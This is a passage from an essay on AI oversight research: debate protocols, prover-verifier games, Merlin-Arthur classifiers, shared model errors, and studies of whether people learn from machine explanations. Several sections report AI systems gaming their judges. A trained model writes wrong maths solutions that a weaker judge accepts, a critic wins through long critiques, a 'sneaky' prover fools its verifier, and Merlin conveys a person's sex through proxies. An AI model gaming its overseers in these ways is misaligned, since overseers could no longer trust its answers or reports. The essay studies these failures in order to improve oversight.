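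Those three and a colleague have since designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random. If she falsely claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must fail to do so. One random pick catches her at least 25% of the time, and ten picks at least 94%. If each paper's reliability depends on another layer of evidence, and so on for five layers, the chance per attempt falls to 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024.

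Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol for every question, whatever the other side does. The same paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress would require assumptions about how people's answers relate to one another.

### Debates with real judges

These theorems assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued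 for one of the statements, which could be the false one.

| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | A debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | A debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made them abandon their wrong beliefs and guess would also have raised their score. Combining several people's votes after the debate gave better results, with 62.5% of group decisions correct. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Among the AI judges in the table, Claude Sonnet 4's drop could have been due to chance, but Gemma's was too large to be explained that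 way.

People also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever sways the judge.

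One possible defence is to decide beforehand what counts as evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person questioning an AI system should be free to adapt her questions to its answers but should keep a fixed rule for accepting its claim. For instance, a reader could decide to accept a claim about a Lean proof only if the explainer identifies the lines that support it.

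A critic can sometimes help a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's answers. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

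Elasky and colleagues note that debate did best in earlier experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. That is encouraging for translations, because their readers are usually in the judge's position. An explainer of a Lean proof can quote the disputed line. Settling a dispute about an activation would instead require an experiment, such as the one that replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude. If the two explainers had predicted different answers beforehand, the reader could judge the result without understanding the activation.

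### Training with a critic

Debate could matter more during training, when a model has time to discover its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy started to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers used the real answers instead of a judge.

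The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques got longer and it won almost every time, even against correct solutions. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real error. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with false steps but a correct answer was still supposed to win. This kind of training can improve answers without making the explanations faithful.

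Explainers can also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step before a third model judged the result. Compared with a debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow than an argument, but it then depends even more on the two models not making the same mistake.

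### Solutions written to be checked

A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. It borrows two requirements from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Completeness* means the verifier accepts correct solutions from an honest prover, and *soundness* means no prover can get it to accept a wrong one.

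In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this to school maths problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for convincing a small verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover for convincing it with wrong ones. They then trained the verifier on both provers' solutions and repeated the process over several rounds. The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle, and the verifier became harder to fool.

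They also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge over successive rounds of training, even though only a small model had checked them. But it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

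The game worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation, but became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. It also failed when the prover and verifier were the same size, perhaps because the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. On their test, the translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

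Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of their translations met this standard. This is a much weaker requirement than each claim in the translation being true of the source. The translator could still replace the solver's reasoning with a completely different argument, as happened between the Navier–Stokes paper and its code. That matters to someone who wants to know how the solver found the answer, but not to someone who just wants an answer they can check.

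### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A selection of evidence can also mislead when the selector and the reader share a private code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical program, Arthur, that has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and a second program, Merlin, that shows Arthur one piece of each picture. Every picture contains both sea and sky, so neither distinguishes boats from islands. But if Merlin always shows sea for boats and sky for islands, Arthur can learn the code and get every answer right. Anyone who took the chosen piece as an explanation would wrongly conclude that sea indicates a boat.

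A third program, Morgana, makes this code useless. Like Merlin, Morgana picks pieces of pictures, but it tries to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which program sent a piece, and it can answer "don't know". As long as Arthur relies on the code, Morgana can fool it by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur therefore learns to ignore sea and sky, and Merlin has to show something that really distinguishes the classes, such as a mast. Replacing an NLA's reconstructor with an independent one exposes private codes in a similar way.

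The method also guarantees how informative Merlin's pieces are. Their *precision* is the chance that another picture containing the same piece belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, then

precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks),

where *c* is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer with Merlin's help and *s* is how often Morgana fools him, each measured in the class where it is higher. The number *k* is larger if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding suitable pieces, or if those pieces are spread over many pictures in one class and crowded into a few in the other.

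Suppose *c* is 5% and *s* is 2%. If *k* is 1, the precision is at least 93%, so a piece provides on average at least 0.63 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. If *k* is 20, the guaranteed precision falls to 65% and the guaranteed average information to 0.07 bits.

Crowding weakens the guarantee because it gives Morgana few chances to expose a code. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, six pictures in one class each show a different fruit, and one picture in the other class shows all six. An apple appears once in each class, so it doesn't indicate which class a picture belongs to. But if Merlin uses fruit as a code for the first class, Morgana can exploit it in only one picture. Researchers can measure *c* and *s* on test data, but they can't easily measure *k* for complex data and have to assume it is small.

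Wäldchen and colleagues also used census data to train a program to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin avoided the penalty by showing education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana, Merlin showed the person's sex despite a moderate penalty. Under a larger penalty Merlin hid it, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped. When the data also included marital status, however, Merlin could use that to convey a person's sex.

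These experiments used small datasets and simple features. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from pixels to concepts that people can read, which are closer to a written explanation. The guarantee still covers only how well a feature predicts the class, and a good predictor may not be a cause.

### Mistakes that rivals share

Two explainers can expose an error only if one of them recognises it. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only 1% of claims. But if half of each explainer's mistakes are also made by the other, they share a mistake on 5% of claims and won't dispute those claims.

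Language models share many mistakes. When the models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, so better explainers aren't necessarily more independent.

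For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a debate could do better than a vote by letting the minority argue its case. Assigning one side to attack an answer can also help, since a model looking for mistakes may find one it would have made itself. But the judge still has to recognise the better argument. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model more readily accepts another model's wrong answer that it might have given itself.

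### Omissions and missing concepts

Even explainers that know all the facts may leave out something important. For example, factor A might raise the risk of a disease on average but lower it in people with both B and C. If two explainers can choose their own answers to "Does A raise the risk on average?", both will answer yes, and neither gains by mentioning the exception. An explainer assigned to argue "no" would probably mention it, because it is the best evidence for that side.

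Researchers could instead reward a critic for finding omissions. But every short account leaves out most of its source, so the critic could always find one. The judge would have to know which omissions matter for the reader's purpose, and a reader who knew that could often have asked about them herself.

A reader may also be unable to judge a single step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that methods like debate usually assume that a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In difficult research, experts will still disagree on some of these questions, such as how much one experiment should count as evidence. Dividing the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether they are.

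Suppose two explainers of the Riemann proof disagree about a property of a theta lift. A reader who doesn't know what a theta lift is can ask them to define it, but the definition will use other terms she doesn't know, and the twenty rounds in the first example don't include time to learn the subject. The explainers could keep dividing the dispute until it came down to a single line of Lean, and the kernel could then settle it without her. She would know which explainer was right about that line, but she might still not know what it contributes to the proof.

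## Do people gain real understanding from translated machine knowledge?

One way to test whether a reader understands a proof, and not just which explainer is right about one line, is to give her a new problem that needs the same idea and have her work on it without the explainers. If she does better than similar people who never had the explanation, she learned something from it.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988 for programs that learn from data. A *weak* learner predicts better as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than people who have studied only the data.

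The comparison matters because people can learn a good deal from examples alone. The effect of an explanation is therefore

E = (average score with the explanation) − (average score after studying the same examples without it).

If E is negative, the explanation did harm.

### Rules that students could not find

Muggleton and colleagues knew of no system shown to meet Michie's highest standard, so they tested one called Metagol. Their participants were 43 cognitive science students who could already read Prolog, the programming language in which Metagol writes its rules.

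The students imagined a laboratory with substances called aa, ab and so on. They saw a list of which substances turned into which others under two reactions, and ten test results that labelled pairs of substances "exothermic" or not. The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if the first substance turns into the second in two steps, using either reaction for each step. For example, ac turns into ag and ag turns into an, so the pair (ac, an) is exothermic. The pair (ad, ai) is not, because ad turns into ai in a single step. The rule is the "grandparent" relation with the names changed, but the students didn't know that.

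Twenty-two of the students first tried to work out the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions that required the rule. After they read the rules Metagol had learned from the same kind of data, their average rose to 5.24. Practice probably explains little of this, since 21 students who read the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33.

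Metagol therefore met Michie's standard, at least for this problem. But the rules were only four lines long and in a language the students knew, so the students could read the source structure without translation. They also only had to apply the rule, not use the idea in another subject.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that recognising a concept helps people understand its definition. People read short Prolog definitions of family relations, answered questions about them and tried to name them. For the hardest relation, "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Finding the name may have helped them, or people who read Prolog better may do better at both tasks.

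### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct explanation can leave people worse off than none. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that people could not rely on their experience. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into explanations made of text and pictures. Everyone practised on the same kind of positions and found out the right moves, but only half also saw the explanations.

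The rules use the term *pair* for two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

| Moves needed to win | The program's rule | Effect of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Complete a line | None found |
| Two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | People did better |
| Three | Make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you a win in two | People did worse |

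These results come from 58 people the researchers chose because their scores before training were neither very high nor very low. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and a trial of the island game with students was too small to support a conclusion.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a *cognitive window*. An explanation helps only if using it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it. Checking the rule for winning in one move is the same work as looking for a line to complete, so that rule falls short. The rule for winning in two moves meets this requirement because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply the opponent could make.

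The explanation also has to be small enough to learn. They measure this by the number of different rules that a learner would have to tell apart,

mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n),

where *n* is the number of clauses in the rule, *m* is the number of templates a clause can follow, *p* is the number of basic ideas it can use and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the island game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each further clause multiplies the number by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about a thousand possible rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven.

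The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. Ai and colleagues estimate from people's descriptions of their own strategies that the students could manage about four clauses and the other participants about two. Someone who remembers only "make a pair" from the longest rule may choose worse moves than someone who has learned no rule and looks ahead.

The finding of harm is better supported than the formula. The researchers estimated the limits from some of the people whose results the limits are supposed to explain, so the formula still needs to be tested with new people and a different game.

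If the formula is roughly right, it is a strong argument for teaching a long rule in parts. If a learner first masters three of the seven clauses as a single new idea, that lesson involves about 33,000 possible rules. The learner then has three basic ideas instead of two, so learning the other four clauses involves 4⁴ × 3¹², or about 136 million. The two lessons together involve about one 250th of the original 34 billion. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) develops this approach, and its participants rediscovered an efficient method of sorting after a series of short lessons. But somebody has to find a good place to divide the rule, and machine-generated knowledge may not have one.

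### Language models as teachers

The researchers prepared the explanations for the island game by hand, which takes an expert for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) therefore used language models instead. A program learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Several models described the program's rules in English, another combined their descriptions into one explanation, and AI judges graded the results.

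Each circuit had exactly one faulty part, and the learner had to choose which point to test first. A good test divides the suspects as evenly as possible. If a fraction *p* of them is on the smaller side, the test provides on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit, while one that separates a single suspect from the other seven provides only 0.54.

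The researchers trained 144 people on circuits and then tested them on circuits, on blocked water pipes and on searching an ordered list for a number. The same strategy works for all three, so the last two tasks tested whether people could apply it elsewhere. Forty people learned without explanations, 62 had explanations written by language models, and 42 had short ones written by experts. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any task.

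The AI judges had rated the models' explanations above the hand-made ones that had helped people in the earlier studies. They also gave high marks to some explanations with a serious error, which the researchers noticed and removed before the trial. The participants therefore saw only explanations that experts had approved, but these still did not measurably help.

With groups of this size, the researchers could easily have missed a benefit of less than about half a standard deviation. Better explanations might have worked. Among the 56 people who had done best on the first question, those with the experts' explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. The researchers had not planned that comparison and made several others like it, so the result needs repeating.

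Ai and colleagues suspect that length was the problem. The experts stated the main rule briefly, while the models wrote longer, more elaborate texts. Newer models probably write better than these, but the judges' instructions rewarded depth and detail, so texts written to score well with the same judges could still be too long.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew the rule. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), discussed earlier, started instead from knowledge that existed only in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it could have developed ideas that no human player had thought of.

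The researchers worked in five steps.

1. They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero examines several ways in which the game could continue. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected, and searched for a direction on which the preferred one scored higher throughout.
2. They kept only concepts that another program could learn. For this they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the full program in other positions.
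3. They removed concepts that seemed familiar. They compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on human games, and kept a direction only if it could be built more accurately from the former.
4. They selected positions in which each remaining concept was important.
5. They showed these to four grandmasters. The players first solved some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for them, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

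To illustrate the first step, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the preferred continuation differs from the rejected one by (2, 1) after one move and by (1, −1) after two. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it puts the preferred continuation ahead by 2 and then by 1. The direction (0, 1) doesn't, because it puts the preferred continuation ahead by 1 and then behind by 1. Many directions usually qualify, and the researchers chose ones that relied on as few of the numbers as possible.

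The second step is Michie's test with a program as the student. This is a sensible way to discard directions that contain no usable idea, because a program, unlike a grandmaster, can take thousands of tests. However, an idea that an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn may still be beyond any human player. The third step has a similar weakness, since a concept that players understand can be missing from the recorded games if they seldom get a chance to use it.

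All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than at the start, although some improved much more than others. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by luck, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. That is suggestive, but researchers usually want stronger evidence before ruling out luck.

The study also had no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the gain. After seeing that AlphaZero's answers were often surprising, the players may also have started to look for surprising moves without grasping any particular concept. A comparison group of other strong players could test for both effects by studying AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen for unrelated concepts. If they improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain.

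The study is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine's internal states. But no one put the concepts into words for the players, so it doesn't show that a written description would have taught them the same thing.

### Using a finding without understanding it

Scientists can test the knowledge they extract from a model by applying it. Vinuesa and colleagues describe an example from turbulence research, where engineers want to reduce the drag on a surface. Researchers used a method called SHAP to find which parts of a flow mattered most to a neural network's predictions.

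SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a network predicts 0 given no information about the flow, 4 given only region A, 2 given only region B, and 10 given both. Adding A raises the prediction by 4 if A comes first and by 8 if it comes second, so A gets the average, 6. B gets 4 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to 10.

The researchers then trained a second network to control the flow and rewarded it for weakening the structures that SHAP had identified. In simulations, this reduced drag more than rewarding a controller for low drag did. The result is good evidence that the structures matter, since targeting irrelevant ones would be unlikely to work so well. But a simulated flow is easier to measure and control than the air around a real vehicle, so experiments could still give different results.

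This check tests the explanation, not whether people understood it. One program identified the structures and another acted on them, so the method could have worked even if no engineer had learned why those structures sustain the turbulence. To apply Michie's test, researchers would check whether engineers who had seen the SHAP results could design a better surface than engineers who had not.

### Proofs that experts have made their own

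Research mathematicians show that they understand a new proof when they simplify it or derive further results from it. Computer scientists did this with several AI proofs in the autumn of 2026.

In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers. Many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and had used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. The new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. This would save only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, so the result matters because it refutes the assumption. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

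In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest set of roads joining a group of towns. The method makes no random choices, and the number of steps it takes is proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had been looking for such a method for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

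In the same month, an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is about low-degree formulas that take many yes-or-no variables and always give a value between 0 and 1. It states that if the value of such a formula varies substantially, at least one variable has a substantial influence on it. This implies that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining variable until the rest hardly matter. The proof passed verification in Lean, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

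These proofs had several advantages over the much longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Each answers a question that specialists had studied for years, so they already had the concepts they needed and knew which approaches had failed. A few people could also work through the whole argument without dividing it among experts in several advanced theories. In the first two cases, the experts wrote the published account themselves. To simplify a step they had to find out what it was for, whereas a reader can skim a step she doesn't follow. Their account also describes the proof they checked. When an AI system writes both the paper and the code, as OpenAI's did for the Navier–Stokes equations, the paper might describe a different proof from the one in the code.

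Three successes aren't enough to show which of these advantages was decisive. That would require comparing the successes with similar proofs that experts tried and failed to absorb. It is also unclear how much the experts relied on AI while simplifying the proofs. Heidari and Mohseni would want a research community to be able to reproduce such an argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems. Strengthening a theorem partly meets this standard, but the evidence would be more convincing if people used the same ideas to prove something that no AI system had proved for them.

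### Feeling that one understands

People's reports that they understand something are weaker evidence than a new result, because people often think they understand more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

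Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could strengthen such illusions among scientists. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations also tend to mistake access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answer test questions with AI help overestimate what they know.

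Messeri and Crockett add that people prefer explanations that are simple, broad and expressed in numbers, and that such explanations can make people feel they understand something when they understand little of it. A good translation often has the same qualities, so readers may feel they understand a subject after reading an accurate summary that has taught them very little. Messeri and Crockett do not expect better AI models to solve this problem, because it doesn't depend on the models making mistakes.

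Much of their evidence comes from search engines and from trust in other people, so it does not show how large the effect would be for scientists who read AI translations in their own field. Experts may be better at noticing gaps in an explanation. But research on language models is consistent with their findings. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more likely to be right.

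AI help can also reduce what people learn. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people had to learn a new programming library. Those who had AI assistance did not save a significant amount of time, and afterward they understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at finding errors in code. The assistant was there to help with the work, and a system designed to teach might do better. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with the help of AI.

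A whole field can have a related illusion. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists may come to treat the questions AI tools can answer as the only ones worth asking. Similarly, researchers who read thousands of fluent translations of a model's activations could start to assume that the model contains only what the translations describe.

An individual reader can also easily check her own understanding with Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. If she closes the translation and writes out how the result works, she will probably find steps she can't fill in. But this reveals only the gaps in her own account. If the translation was false and she has learned it well, she will write a complete and confident explanation of a result the machine never produced. Testing her on a new problem could expose that mistake too, provided somebody can find the right answer without relying on the translator.
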